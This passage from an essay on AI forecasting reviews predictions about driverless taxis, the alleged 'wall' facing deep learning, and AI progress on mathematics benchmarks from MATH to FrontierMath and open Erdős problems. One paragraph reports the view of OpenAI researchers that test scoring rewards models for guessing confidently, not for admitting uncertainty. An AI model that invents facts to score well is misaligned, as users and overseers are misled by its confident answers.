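Unlike Hinton, many of the people who made forecasts about driverless cars were executives who hoped to sell the cars or the rides. Ford, Lyft and Tesla all missed the dates they forecast. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in a taxi service by 2021. John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, wrote in the same year that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. Elon Musk expected a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

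The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor whose company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, keeps a list of twenty such predictions by executives from around 2017. Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025 and none had come true. Musk was still making such predictions in October 2025, when he said that Tesla's service in Austin, which then had about 30 cars with a safety person in the front seat, would have 500 by the end of the year. A month later the target was to double the fleet, which would have made about 60.

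Brooks published his own predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to score them every year until 2050. Most give a date before which something will not happen.

| Driverless taxi service | Not before | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In one major US city, with fixed stops | 2021 | Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| In 10 major US cities, with the cars also used with drivers | 2025 | Waymo reached 10 cities by March 2026, without that dual use |
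| In 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo serves 15 cities |
| In part of a major US city, with stops anywhere | 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service came close by 2024 |

These predictions held up far better than the executives' promises, and Brooks deserves credit for putting dates on them. But a forecast that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year is wrong only if it happens sooner. If driverless taxis had never appeared, every row of the table would have counted as correct. The most informative rows are therefore those where events came early, such as San Francisco, where Brooks was too pessimistic by about eight years.

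He disputes this, because Waymo's cars can request help from remote staff, and in 2018 "driverless" meant that they would not need it. He has a point about what companies promised, but for a passenger or a taxi driver, what matters is whether anyone is at the wheel. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, his update from mid-2026, Brooks relaxes the definition for the 50-city prediction and declares it correct before its deadline. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and did not believe it could grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo has passed ten, but it would have to more than triple its current number of cities by the end of 2027 to prove him wrong.

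He grades another of his forecasts more generously. He had predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling that prediction, although his own account of how they work makes clear that they are deep learning.

### The problem of rare events

A car that drives 99.9% of miles without a failure looks excellent in a demonstration, because it will complete a ten-mile trip 99 times out of 100. But Waymo's fleet was driving over four million miles a week in February 2026, and at that failure rate it would have had about 4,000 failures every week. Engineers can fix the common ones first, but that leaves a long list of situations that may each occur only once in many thousands of miles.

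An empty Waymo tried to squeeze past a delivery truck that was unloading a nine-foot pallet on the steep, narrow street outside Brooks's house in San Francisco. Brooks walked toward the car to make it back up, but it tried twice more before turning around, probably because a remote worker had told it to. A human driver would have understood that the truck wasn't going to move and gone another way.

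Rare events can also strike many cars at once, and a helper who can look after 40 cars on an ordinary day can't help them all at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to staff to confirm that this was safe. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections until the company suspended the service.

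The rarity of fatal crashes also makes it slow to prove that a driverless car is safe. A developer can check an image model against 10,000 stored X-rays in an afternoon, but Americans drive roughly 83 million miles for every death on the road. If driverless cars were as dangerous as human drivers, their chance of covering n million miles without a death would be e^(−n/83), which falls below 5% at about 250 million miles. A company would therefore need to cover at least that distance without a death to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that its cars kill fewer people. Any death along the way lengthens the test, and a major change to the software casts doubt on the older miles.

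### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, dominates the American market. It operated in five US cities at the start of 2026 and had promised five more. By 3 November it operated in 15, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Waymo had scheduled commercial service in London for September, but by the middle of that month it had no permit, as Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*.

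Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to *Waymo* on the Greek news site Liberal.gr. Uber provides more than a million rides an hour, so it matches that weekly total in less than half an hour. Waymo's growth in California has since slowed. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from the state regulator to estimate about 357,000 rides a week in September. That was a record and 50% more than a year earlier, but only 8% above the previous peak in April. Some of the slowdown came from Waymo taking its cars off freeways in May after several safety incidents. It began to return them only at the end of July. In the third quarter, nearly 48% of the miles that Waymo's cars drove in California were without a passenger.

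The safety record is good. Waymo's own published analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Crashes with any injury were 82% rarer. The human figures exclude freeways and rest partly on an estimate of how many crashes drivers never report. The cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

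An independent study supports this finding. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, cleaned up the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The reduction in San Francisco was only 35%, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though Waymo had driven few miles there. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so the result can't be extended to Waymo's competitors. Despite the low crash rate, federal agencies have been investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses.

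The human helpers are fewer than critics have suggested. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. They advise the car but do not steer it. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half work in the Philippines, which came out when Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies. Brooks wrote in January that cars were believed to need such help every few miles. The regulator's data for California show 161,824 stops with remote assistance in the third quarter, or one every 206 miles, although cars may also ask for advice without stopping. Waymo also needs people to clean and charge the cars, and it pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger has left open.

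### Why software took over one job and not the other

CheXNet beat a panel of radiologists within about a year of Hinton's forecast, but nine years later radiologists still sign the reports. Driving software took longer than forecast to become good enough. Once it could handle one city, it took over the whole task of driving there, and the service then spread city by city.

Part of the difference is that a hospital that buys a model gets help with one step in a longer process, and its own doctors remain responsible for the patient, while Waymo sells the whole ride. Waymo runs the cars, writes the software, employs the helpers and answers to the regulator, so it can reorganize the work around the machine and assign the remaining tasks to people. The most similar medical tool is IDx-DR, whose maker also limits where it may operate and accepts liability for its mistakes.

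The forecasters therefore made different errors. Hinton treated reading images as a radiologist's whole job. The car executives were right that driving was most of a taxi driver's job, but they assumed that a car that could drive well on most days was nearly ready. Their missed forecasts were easy to mistake for evidence of a plateau. General Motors suspended the service run by Cruise, then one of Waymo's main rivals, after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023, and gave up on it in December 2024. Over the next 15 months, Waymo expanded from three cities to ten.

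## Warnings between 2017 and 2022 that deep learning had reached a wall

While car makers were missing their deadlines, several researchers and a Facebook executive warned that deep learning was nearing its limits. Some thought progress was becoming too expensive, and others thought that no amount of spending would produce certain abilities. Costs did rise steeply, but companies were willing to pay far more than the critics had assumed. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and the best known of the critics, pointed to some weaknesses that disappeared within a few years and to others that persist in late 2026.

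### Diminishing returns in vision and speech

On 18 December 2017, the Google engineer François Chollet said that for most problems that deep learning had transformed, such as vision and speech, "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". Chollet wrote the neural network library Keras and later devised the ARC-AGI puzzle tests. Marcus (2018) quoted his remark at the start of his own critique, *Deep Learning*.

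Results from the ImageNet contest support Chollet on vision. The winner's error rate fell from AlexNet's 15.3% in 2012 to 3.6% in 2015, and then to 2.3% in 2017, the contest's last year. It fell by almost 12 percentage points in the first three years and by little more than one in the next two, partly because so little error was left.

But Chollet's remark did not cover language, where the largest gains were about to come. Six months earlier, researchers at Google had published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Chollet was describing two fields that had already had their breakthrough, so it was a stretch to read him as saying that deep learning in general was slowing down.

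### Marcus's ten limits

Marcus went further and wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He listed ten limits, starting with how much data it needs. A person who is told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can say at once whether she has one. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning a concept from a definition and worked best with thousands or millions of examples.

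The skills that networks learned were often shallow. A program that had mastered the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to the passages that sixteen question-answering systems had to read, the systems' average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

Three more of Marcus's limits concerned language and common sense. Networks treated a sentence as a flat string of words and missed the clauses nested inside it. They could not draw conclusions that a text leaves unstated, such as who is leaving in "John promised Mary to leave" and in "John promised to leave Mary". They also made little use of what people already know. Marcus thought deep learning had little to offer on questions such as whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. The remaining five limits were that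 networks do not distinguish correlation from cause, depend on a stable world, do not show how they reach their answers, can't be fully trusted and are hard to build dependable products with.

Marcus traced many of these problems to a weakness he had demonstrated in 1997. He trained small networks to copy a number, written in binary, from input to output. All the training examples were even numbers, so the last digit was always 0. The networks correctly copied some even numbers that were not in the training data, but they turned 15 (1111) into 14 (1110). This is as expected from backpropagation, which multiplies the adjustment to each weight by the input that the weight carries. A weight on an input that is always 0 therefore never changes, and the output unit for the last digit learns only to stay off. Adding hidden units or layers made no difference. Marcus concluded that networks can fill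 in the gaps between their training examples but fail outside the range that the examples cover.

He gave no date or probability for any of this and did not forecast an end to deep learning. He wanted researchers to treat it as "one tool among many" and combine it with rule-based symbolic AI. MIT Technology Review (2018) was tempted to agree that deep learning was not the silver bullet many people thought it was.

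### Who would pay for more compute?

Jerome Pesenti, then Facebook's vice president of AI, was more worried about money. In an interview quoted in *Facebook VP* (Becker's Hospital Review), he said the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold each year. It was then in seven figures and could not reach "nine or 10 figures", he said, because "nobody can afford that". At some point, "we're going to hit the wall". He had been more cautious in July 2019, when he told a conference that extra compute would still bring gains, but more slowly (VentureBeat, 2019).

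Neil Thompson of MIT and his co-authors tried to measure the problem, and brought their argument to a wider readership in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2021. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, collected 1,058 papers on tasks such as labeling photographs, translating and answering questions. For ImageNet, they plotted each network's error against the compute it used, with both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a straight line with a slope of −0.11. The error therefore falls as compute to the power 0.11. Turned around, since 1/0.11 is about 9:

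compute ∝ (1/error)^9

Halving the error takes 2^9, or 512, times as much compute. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent is 7 to 13.9, so the multiple could be anywhere from 128 to about 15,000.

Theory predicts part of this. Statistical error shrinks at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many. Thompson and colleagues argue that the network must grow in step with the data, so it must also be four times as large. The computation needed for training depends on the product of the two, so it rises sixteenfold, which corresponds to an exponent of 4. For actual networks, it rose much faster as error fell, and Thompson and colleagues took the gap as a sign that better methods might exist.

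They then projected what lower error rates on ImageNet would cost. The best network at the time had an error rate of 11.5% when allowed one guess per picture, rather than the five allowed in the contest. They tried two curves, one in which compute grows as a power of performance, as above, and one in which it grows exponentially.

| Error rate on ImageNet | Training cost, power curve | Training cost, exponential curve |
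|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (reached by 2020) | $1 million | $1 million |
| 5% | $100 billion | $10^19 |
| 1% | $10^20 | $10^112 |

The world economy produces roughly $10^14 a year. Both curves fitted the past data about equally well, but they already differ by a factor of 100 million at an error rate of 5%, which is a good reason not to treat any of these figures as a reliable cost estimate.

Even the $100 billion figure is less certain than it seems. With an exponent of 9, going from 11.5% to 5% takes about 1,800 times the compute, which would cost around $2 billion. The projection uses a factor of 100,000, which matches an exponent of about 14. Thompson and colleagues got that exponent using a less precise measure of compute, based on how many processors each team used, how fast they were and how long they ran. They also estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase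 in compute. At that rate, algorithms alone would provide the equivalent of the 1,800-fold increase in about ten years, although they were unsure whether the estimate held for the very best systems.

Thompson and colleagues offered these sums as a measure of how much more efficient deep learning had to become, not as amounts they expected anyone to pay. They concluded that deep learning could not reach the targets "along current trends", and on ImageNet that conclusion has held up. Google's CoCa network reduced the error to 9.0% in 2022, an improvement that should have taken about nine times the compute under the ninth-power rule. Researchers then largely moved on to other tests.

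They had little reason to aim for the 5% target anyway. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and two colleagues estimated that at least 6% of the labels on ImageNet's test pictures are wrong. A network that named every object correctly would disagree with those labels and miss the target, so the levelling off on ImageNet came partly from errors in the test.

The money went into language models instead. *The price of the frontier*, in which Poleg charts estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the most expensive single training run by July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. The nine-figure run Pesenti discussed therefore turned out to be affordable. A ten-figure run may not be far off, since Epoch AI projected that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

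Final training runs are also only a small part of spending on compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs for models it released. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

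Pesenti was right that costs could not keep rising tenfold a year. If an experiment cost $5 million in 2019, that pace would have taken it to $50 trillion by 2026. Growth from $5 million to $500 million over those seven years is slightly less than a doubling each year. But he misjudged what companies would find worth buying. A hundred million dollars is absurd for a program that labels photographs a little better, but not for one that hundreds of millions of people use to write, translate and code. Pesenti was later excited by the progress of language models, though still skeptical of the term AGI, according to Weights & Biases' *Jerome Pesenti — Large Language Models, PyTorch, and Meta*.

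### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

By March 2022 OpenAI had published its first scaling laws and built GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus argued against the idea that making such models larger would lead to general intelligence. He said the scaling laws measured how well a network predicts words rather than how well it comprehends them. They were also only observed regularities and could fail, much as Moore's law had slowed. He cited work from DeepMind and Google in which larger models became more fluent but not more trustworthy, and he suggested that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

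In one of Marcus's examples, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who had absentmindedly poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drank it and died. Marcus also pointed to a late 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time it is played. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by a score of three to one.

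Marcus was right to object that the falling loss described by the scaling laws doesn't prove that a model understands more, but by the same reasoning a flattening loss curve doesn't prove that it has stopped gaining abilities. ChatGPT appeared eight months after his essay and GPT-4 a year after it. GPT-4 was far better than GPT-3 at the kind of everyday reasoning that Marcus had cited against the older model.

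### How Marcus's claims have fared

In the table below, "still open" means that the weakness persists or nobody has settled the question, and that we can't tell whether the limit is permanent.

| Marcus's claim | Verdict in late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning can't learn a concept from a definition (2018) | Refuted | GPT-3 could already use made-up words after reading what they meant |
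| It has little to offer on common-sense questions (2018) | Refuted | Chatbots answer questions like the one about the carrot without special training |
| It needs far more data than people do (2018) | Partly right | True of pretraining, but a trained model can learn a new task from a few examples |
| It fails outside the range of its training data (2018) | Still open | Training data now cover so much that few tests clearly lie outside them |
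| Nobody can see how it reaches its answers (2018) | Still open | Researchers can trace only parts of what happens in a large model |
| Scaling is approaching diminishing returns (2022) | Partly right | Each gain costs more, but models kept gaining abilities |
| Larger models are more fluent but no more trustworthy (2022) | Partly right | Newer models make fewer mistakes but still invent facts |
| It isn't good enough where one error can cost a life (2022) | Partly right | Waymo's safety record in mapped cities is good, but radiologists still check the scans |
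| AI also needs symbol manipulation (2018 and 2022) | Partly right | Models use calculators, search and program code, but often write the code themselves |
| Deep learning alone won't produce AGI (2018 and 2022) | Still open | No system has settled it, and definitions of AGI differ |

Whether language models need far more data than people do depends on whether we count their training. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reports that the model could use invented words in sensible sentences after being given their definitions, which is close to the schmister test. But language models acquired this ability to learn quickly through extremely slow training. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 14,000 times as many.

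Marcus's warnings about trustworthiness have held up best. Language models still state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. OpenAI researchers acknowledged in September 2025 that hallucination persisted even in the best models. They blamed it partly on tests that give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Training for high scores on such tests rewards guessing, because a model with a 10% chance of guessing a stranger's birthday correctly can expect 0.1 points if it guesses and none if it answers "I don't know".

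The case for symbolic tools is harder to judge because the claim can be read broadly or narrowly. Chatbots now search the web and run programs to do arithmetic, and developers use ordinary software to check answers during reinforcement learning. Marcus can fairly count all of this in his favor. But he also wanted researchers to build symbolic operations into the networks, and the systems that overtook GPT-3 mostly lacted these. Usually, a neural network selects when to use a program, generates the code and processes the result. This supports the view that neural networks benefit from symbolic tools, but not that they need symbolic operations built in.

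Marcus graded the 2022 essay two years after publishing it, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He marked nearly every claim "still true" or pending. He wrote that the essay was about obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling would not be enough to overcome them, and that he had never denied there would be progress. He would only soften the title slightly, to make clear that progress could continue in some directions but not others. He gave a similar account in a later interview with Communications of the ACM.

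The text largely supports this defense. Most of the essay is about reliability, and readers who cite it as a failed forecast that AI would stop improving have often read little beyond the title. But Marcus chose a title about a wall and wrote that deep learning might "already be running into scaling limits", so he is partly responsible for the misreading. He also graded himself generously. A statement that we are "still a long way" from machines that understand language could be called "still true" for decades, because it contains no test. The essay had also doubted that scaling would lead to safe driverless cars, and in March 2024 he wrote that there was "still no commercial rollout", although Waymo had opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

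### "Skeptics were wrong before"

Believers in deep learning often dismiss critics by pointing to earlier ones. Minsky and Papert doubted that deeper networks would be fruitful, and others doubted that networks would ever handle language. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor trace this attitude to the field's history in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Neural network researchers persevered for decades while others told them that their method couldn't work. When someone now tells them that no program can predict crime or job performance well, they tend to assume that the speaker is another uninformed outsider who will soon be proved wrong.

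Narayanan and Kapoor accept that deep learning has done better than its critics expected and that it is more general than earlier methods. They object to extrapolating from that progress, because the old obstacles were technical, such as too little data and too few processors, while many of the new ones come from the settings where people want to use the technology. A network may need to cope with a hospital's routines or with rare events on the road, and a good benchmark score is little evidence that it can. They compare researchers who announce the end of a profession to an inventor of the typewriter who expects it to make writers obsolete.

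Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing about where deep learning's successes end. The AI researcher Rich Sutton had argued that building human expertise into AI systems holds back progress, citing chess, Go, vision and language. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that his argument does not hold outside narrow tasks with clear right answers. A reader objected in the comments that language as a whole is far broader than chess. That objection has grown stronger, because single networks trained by a general method now translate, summarize and write programs. Their best example of a remaining limit is predicting people's lives, where they say deep learning struggles to beat simple statistical formulas. More compute may not help much with this, because the data may not contain the information needed for the prediction.

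The argument from skeptics' past errors also has a statistical flaw. Suppose skeptics name 20 things that neural networks will never do, and they are right about half. After some years, networks have done the other 10. The 10 correct claims remain unsettled, because no amount of waiting can confirm that something will never happen. Someone who looks only at settled cases will find that skeptics were wrong every time. Optimists also benefit when they give no date. For example, no failure so far can refute Hinton's claim in November 2020 that deep learning would "be able to do everything".

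Forecasts with deadlines are a fairer sample, and in that sample skeptics were right much more often. The car executives missed their deadlines, while most of Brooks's cautious dates held up. Among the skeptics, Pesenti was clearly wrong about the limit on spending.

The record counts heavily against assuming that larger or better-trained networks will fail on a question just because today's networks do. Later networks got the schmister, carrot and cranberry juice examples right within a few years. An argument that identifies the cause of a failure is more useful, because we can check whether the cause is still there. Minsky and Papert's theorems depended on having only one layer of trained weights. Marcus's copying networks failed because every training example ended in 0, and larger and more varied training sets leave fewer gaps of that kind. If OpenAI's researchers are right that scoring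 rules encourage models to guess when they are uncertain, developers can change the rules and measure how much hallucination remains.

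## Mathematics: a forecast that was too fast, and later ones that were too slow

Forecasters have both greatly overestimated and greatly underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. In 1958 two founders of AI expected a computer to prove an important new theorem within ten years, and it took almost forty. In 2021 paid forecasters expected AI to need nearly four years to solve half of a set of school contest problems, and a language model did it in less than one. By September 2026 the best model could solve nearly every problem on a test that can occupy specialists for weeks, but it failed on almost all of a set of problems that no mathematician had solved.

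### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell worked on symbolic AI, the rival to Rosenblatt's approach. In December 1955 they conceived the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", according to the memoir *Allen Newell*. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the standard work on the subject, and one of its proofs was neater than the book's. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw listed the program as a co-author of a short article, which the Journal of Symbolic Logic would not publish, according to *The Logic Theorist and its children*.

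Simon and Newell wrote in 1958 that the world now had "machines that think, that learn and that create". They forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem.

Neither had happened by 1968. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colors are enough for any flat map, but they devised the proof themselves and gave the machine nearly 2,000 cases to check. A 1996 result fit the forecast better: a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion a year later. Both forecasts came true almost thirty years late, though a skeptic could still say that the Robbins conjecture was not important enough to count.

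The main obstacle was the number of possible proofs. If a program can choose among ten steps at each point, a five-step proof is one of 100,000 sequences, which is manageable. A 20-step proof is one of 10^20, and a computer trying a billion sequences a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. The Logic Theorist used rules of thumb to discard unpromising steps. Simon and Newell expected such rules to keep improving, but nobody found any that worked well across mathematics.

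### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks by June of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of high school contest problems that his group had helped create. The record was then 6.9%. Steinhardt guessed that most people would score below 50%, and at least one person had told the group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond any model.

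According to *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022), some 60 to 70 people took part in the contest through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They gave a full probability distribution for each score, and the payment rule rewarded them for stating what they really believed. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $80 per person.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score | Within the forecasters' 90% range? |
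|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 (labeling pictures altered to fool the network) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. It wrote out its reasoning, attempted each problem many times and gave the most common answer. Google published the result on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had published a day later, the record on the due date would have been about 7% and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic, so the exact size of the error is not very informative.

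The forecasters' confidence still makes the result worse than an ordinary miss. Suppose two people both forecast 13% and the score turns out to be 50%. The first gave a 90% chance to the range from 5% to 60%, and the second gave the same chance to the range from 5% to 21%. Both missed by 37 points, but the first had warned that the score might be high. If the second person's probabilities follow a bell curve, they imply a chance of less than one in a trillion of a score as high as 50%. Nobody has good grounds for that much confidence about a new technology, so the second forecaster needs a different method, while the first may only need a better central estimate.

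A well-calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges should miss one time in ten. If the four results were independent, at least two of the ranges would miss only about 5% of the time.

The forecasters had some excuses, since the pay was low and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter on some questions. But Eli Lifland, who took part, commented that even with better software he would very probably have put the chance of a 50.3% score below 5%. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, with no limit on the range. Minerva's score reached about the 75th percentile of that forecast four years early.

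A commenter on the post pointed out that in 2021 people had tried only a few models on MATH, without asking them to reason step by step. The low record score was therefore weak evidence of what was possible. On an earlier language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication.

Steinhardt entered the second round himself in July 2022. A year later, he reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the record was 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Both results fell near the middle of his forecasts, at the 41st and 66th percentiles respectively. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better, but the Hypermind forecasts for MMLU were again far too low. Steinhardt had expected experts to do worse than professional forecasters, but concluded that experts could forecast well if they wrote down numbers and had a reason to be careful.

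### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest, high school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems with full proofs, each worth seven points. In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, looked for a question on which their forecasts would differ. They chose whether an AI would be able to win IMO gold by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more (Christiano 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*).

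In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 points on the Olympiad's problems, exactly enough for gold. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, and three former medalists marked OpenAI's. Christiano accepted that the forecast had come true, according to a commenter on his post.

Yudkowsky was closer, but neither forecast was good. Their Brier scores are 0.71 and 0.85, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Under a logarithmic measure that Christiano had proposed, Yudkowsky would get log2(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of credit if there was a gold, and Christiano would get log2(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, if there wasn't. Christiano thought one bit was a small update about whose judgment to trust, and that they would need many more bets.

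Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6 except for certain combinations of topics. Neither model solved problem 6 in 2025. A Google DeepMind system that took up to three days on a problem had solved problem 6 in 2024, but it failed on problem 3, which counted as the hardest that year under Christiano's exceptions.

Other forecasters did about as badly as Christiano, or worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting on other topics. The experts gave an Olympiad gold by 2025 a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The participants were not cautious about technology in general, since they expected far more progress than there was in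 making cheap hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

How much the gold meant depended on what kind of system won it and which problems came up. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned that a specialized system might win by brute force if no problem needed much creativity. In the comments on Christiano's post, a juror from a similar contest estimated that a program with separate tools for geometry and equations might have scored 35 points in 2015. The 2025 winners were language models that wrote their proofs in prose, so the objection about specialized systems applies less to them.

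### FrontierMath Tier 4

Researchers needed harder tests even before the Olympiad result. Epoch AI keeps most of the answers to its FrontierMath benchmark private, and the problems are original. The hardest part, Tier 4, began in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. These problems can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

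| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% | Original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

Part of the rise in scores between early 2026 and June came from corrections to the test. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems. After people checked the flagged problems, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). On the old set, a model could lose points for a right answer. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that every model scored higher on the corrected set, though the ranking changed little.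 We therefore can't use the two halves of the table to calculate a single rate of improvement.

Two of the 43 problems are public and don't count toward the score, so 97.6% means 40 out of 41. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI rounds this to 98% and describes the test as saturated. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September that Astra had also solved the last remaining problem that no earlier model had solved, and that Epoch AI agreed the tier was saturated.

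OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and solutions, which raises the suspicion that its models trained on them. The evidence is against this being the main reason for their high scores. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. If leaked answers had raised its score, we would expect it to do better on the problems OpenAI could see. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88%, though Anthropic did not have OpenAI's access.

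At least one survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate. It predicted a score of 40% on the easier tiers in 2025, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The best score was 2% when the survey began, then jumped to 24% with OpenAI's o3 model. By then forecasters had also seen several years of surprises on other tests.

### Problems that nobody has solved

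Every Tier 4 problem had a known answer, and a model only had to produce a number or formula that matched it. Research mathematicians work on problems that nobody has solved yet, and they have to prove that their answers are correct.

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of them easy to state and very hard to solve. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists 1,217 of them on a website, and 652 remain unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five AI systems on 68 that were still open in August 2026. Each system had $300 per problem to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%.

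This is far below its 97.6% on Tier 4, but the test was designed to be hard. Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty from those still open in August, which excluded any that AI had already solved. A larger budget might raise the score. Attempting the whole set cost at most $20,400, or about $10,000 for each of Astra's two solutions, which is cheap if mathematicians care about the results.

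A correct proof may also not be new, and Lean cannot check whether a theorem has already been published. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Bloom, who had listed the problems as open without knowing of these papers, objected publicly to the announcement. Finding forgotten papers is still useful to mathematicians.

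Independent mathematicians have confirmed some new results. Will Brian of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte checked GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to an open problem he had contributed to a separate Epoch AI collection. He found the solution correct and planned to publish it, according to AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem*. Three other models later solved the problem once Epoch AI gave them suitable supporting software.

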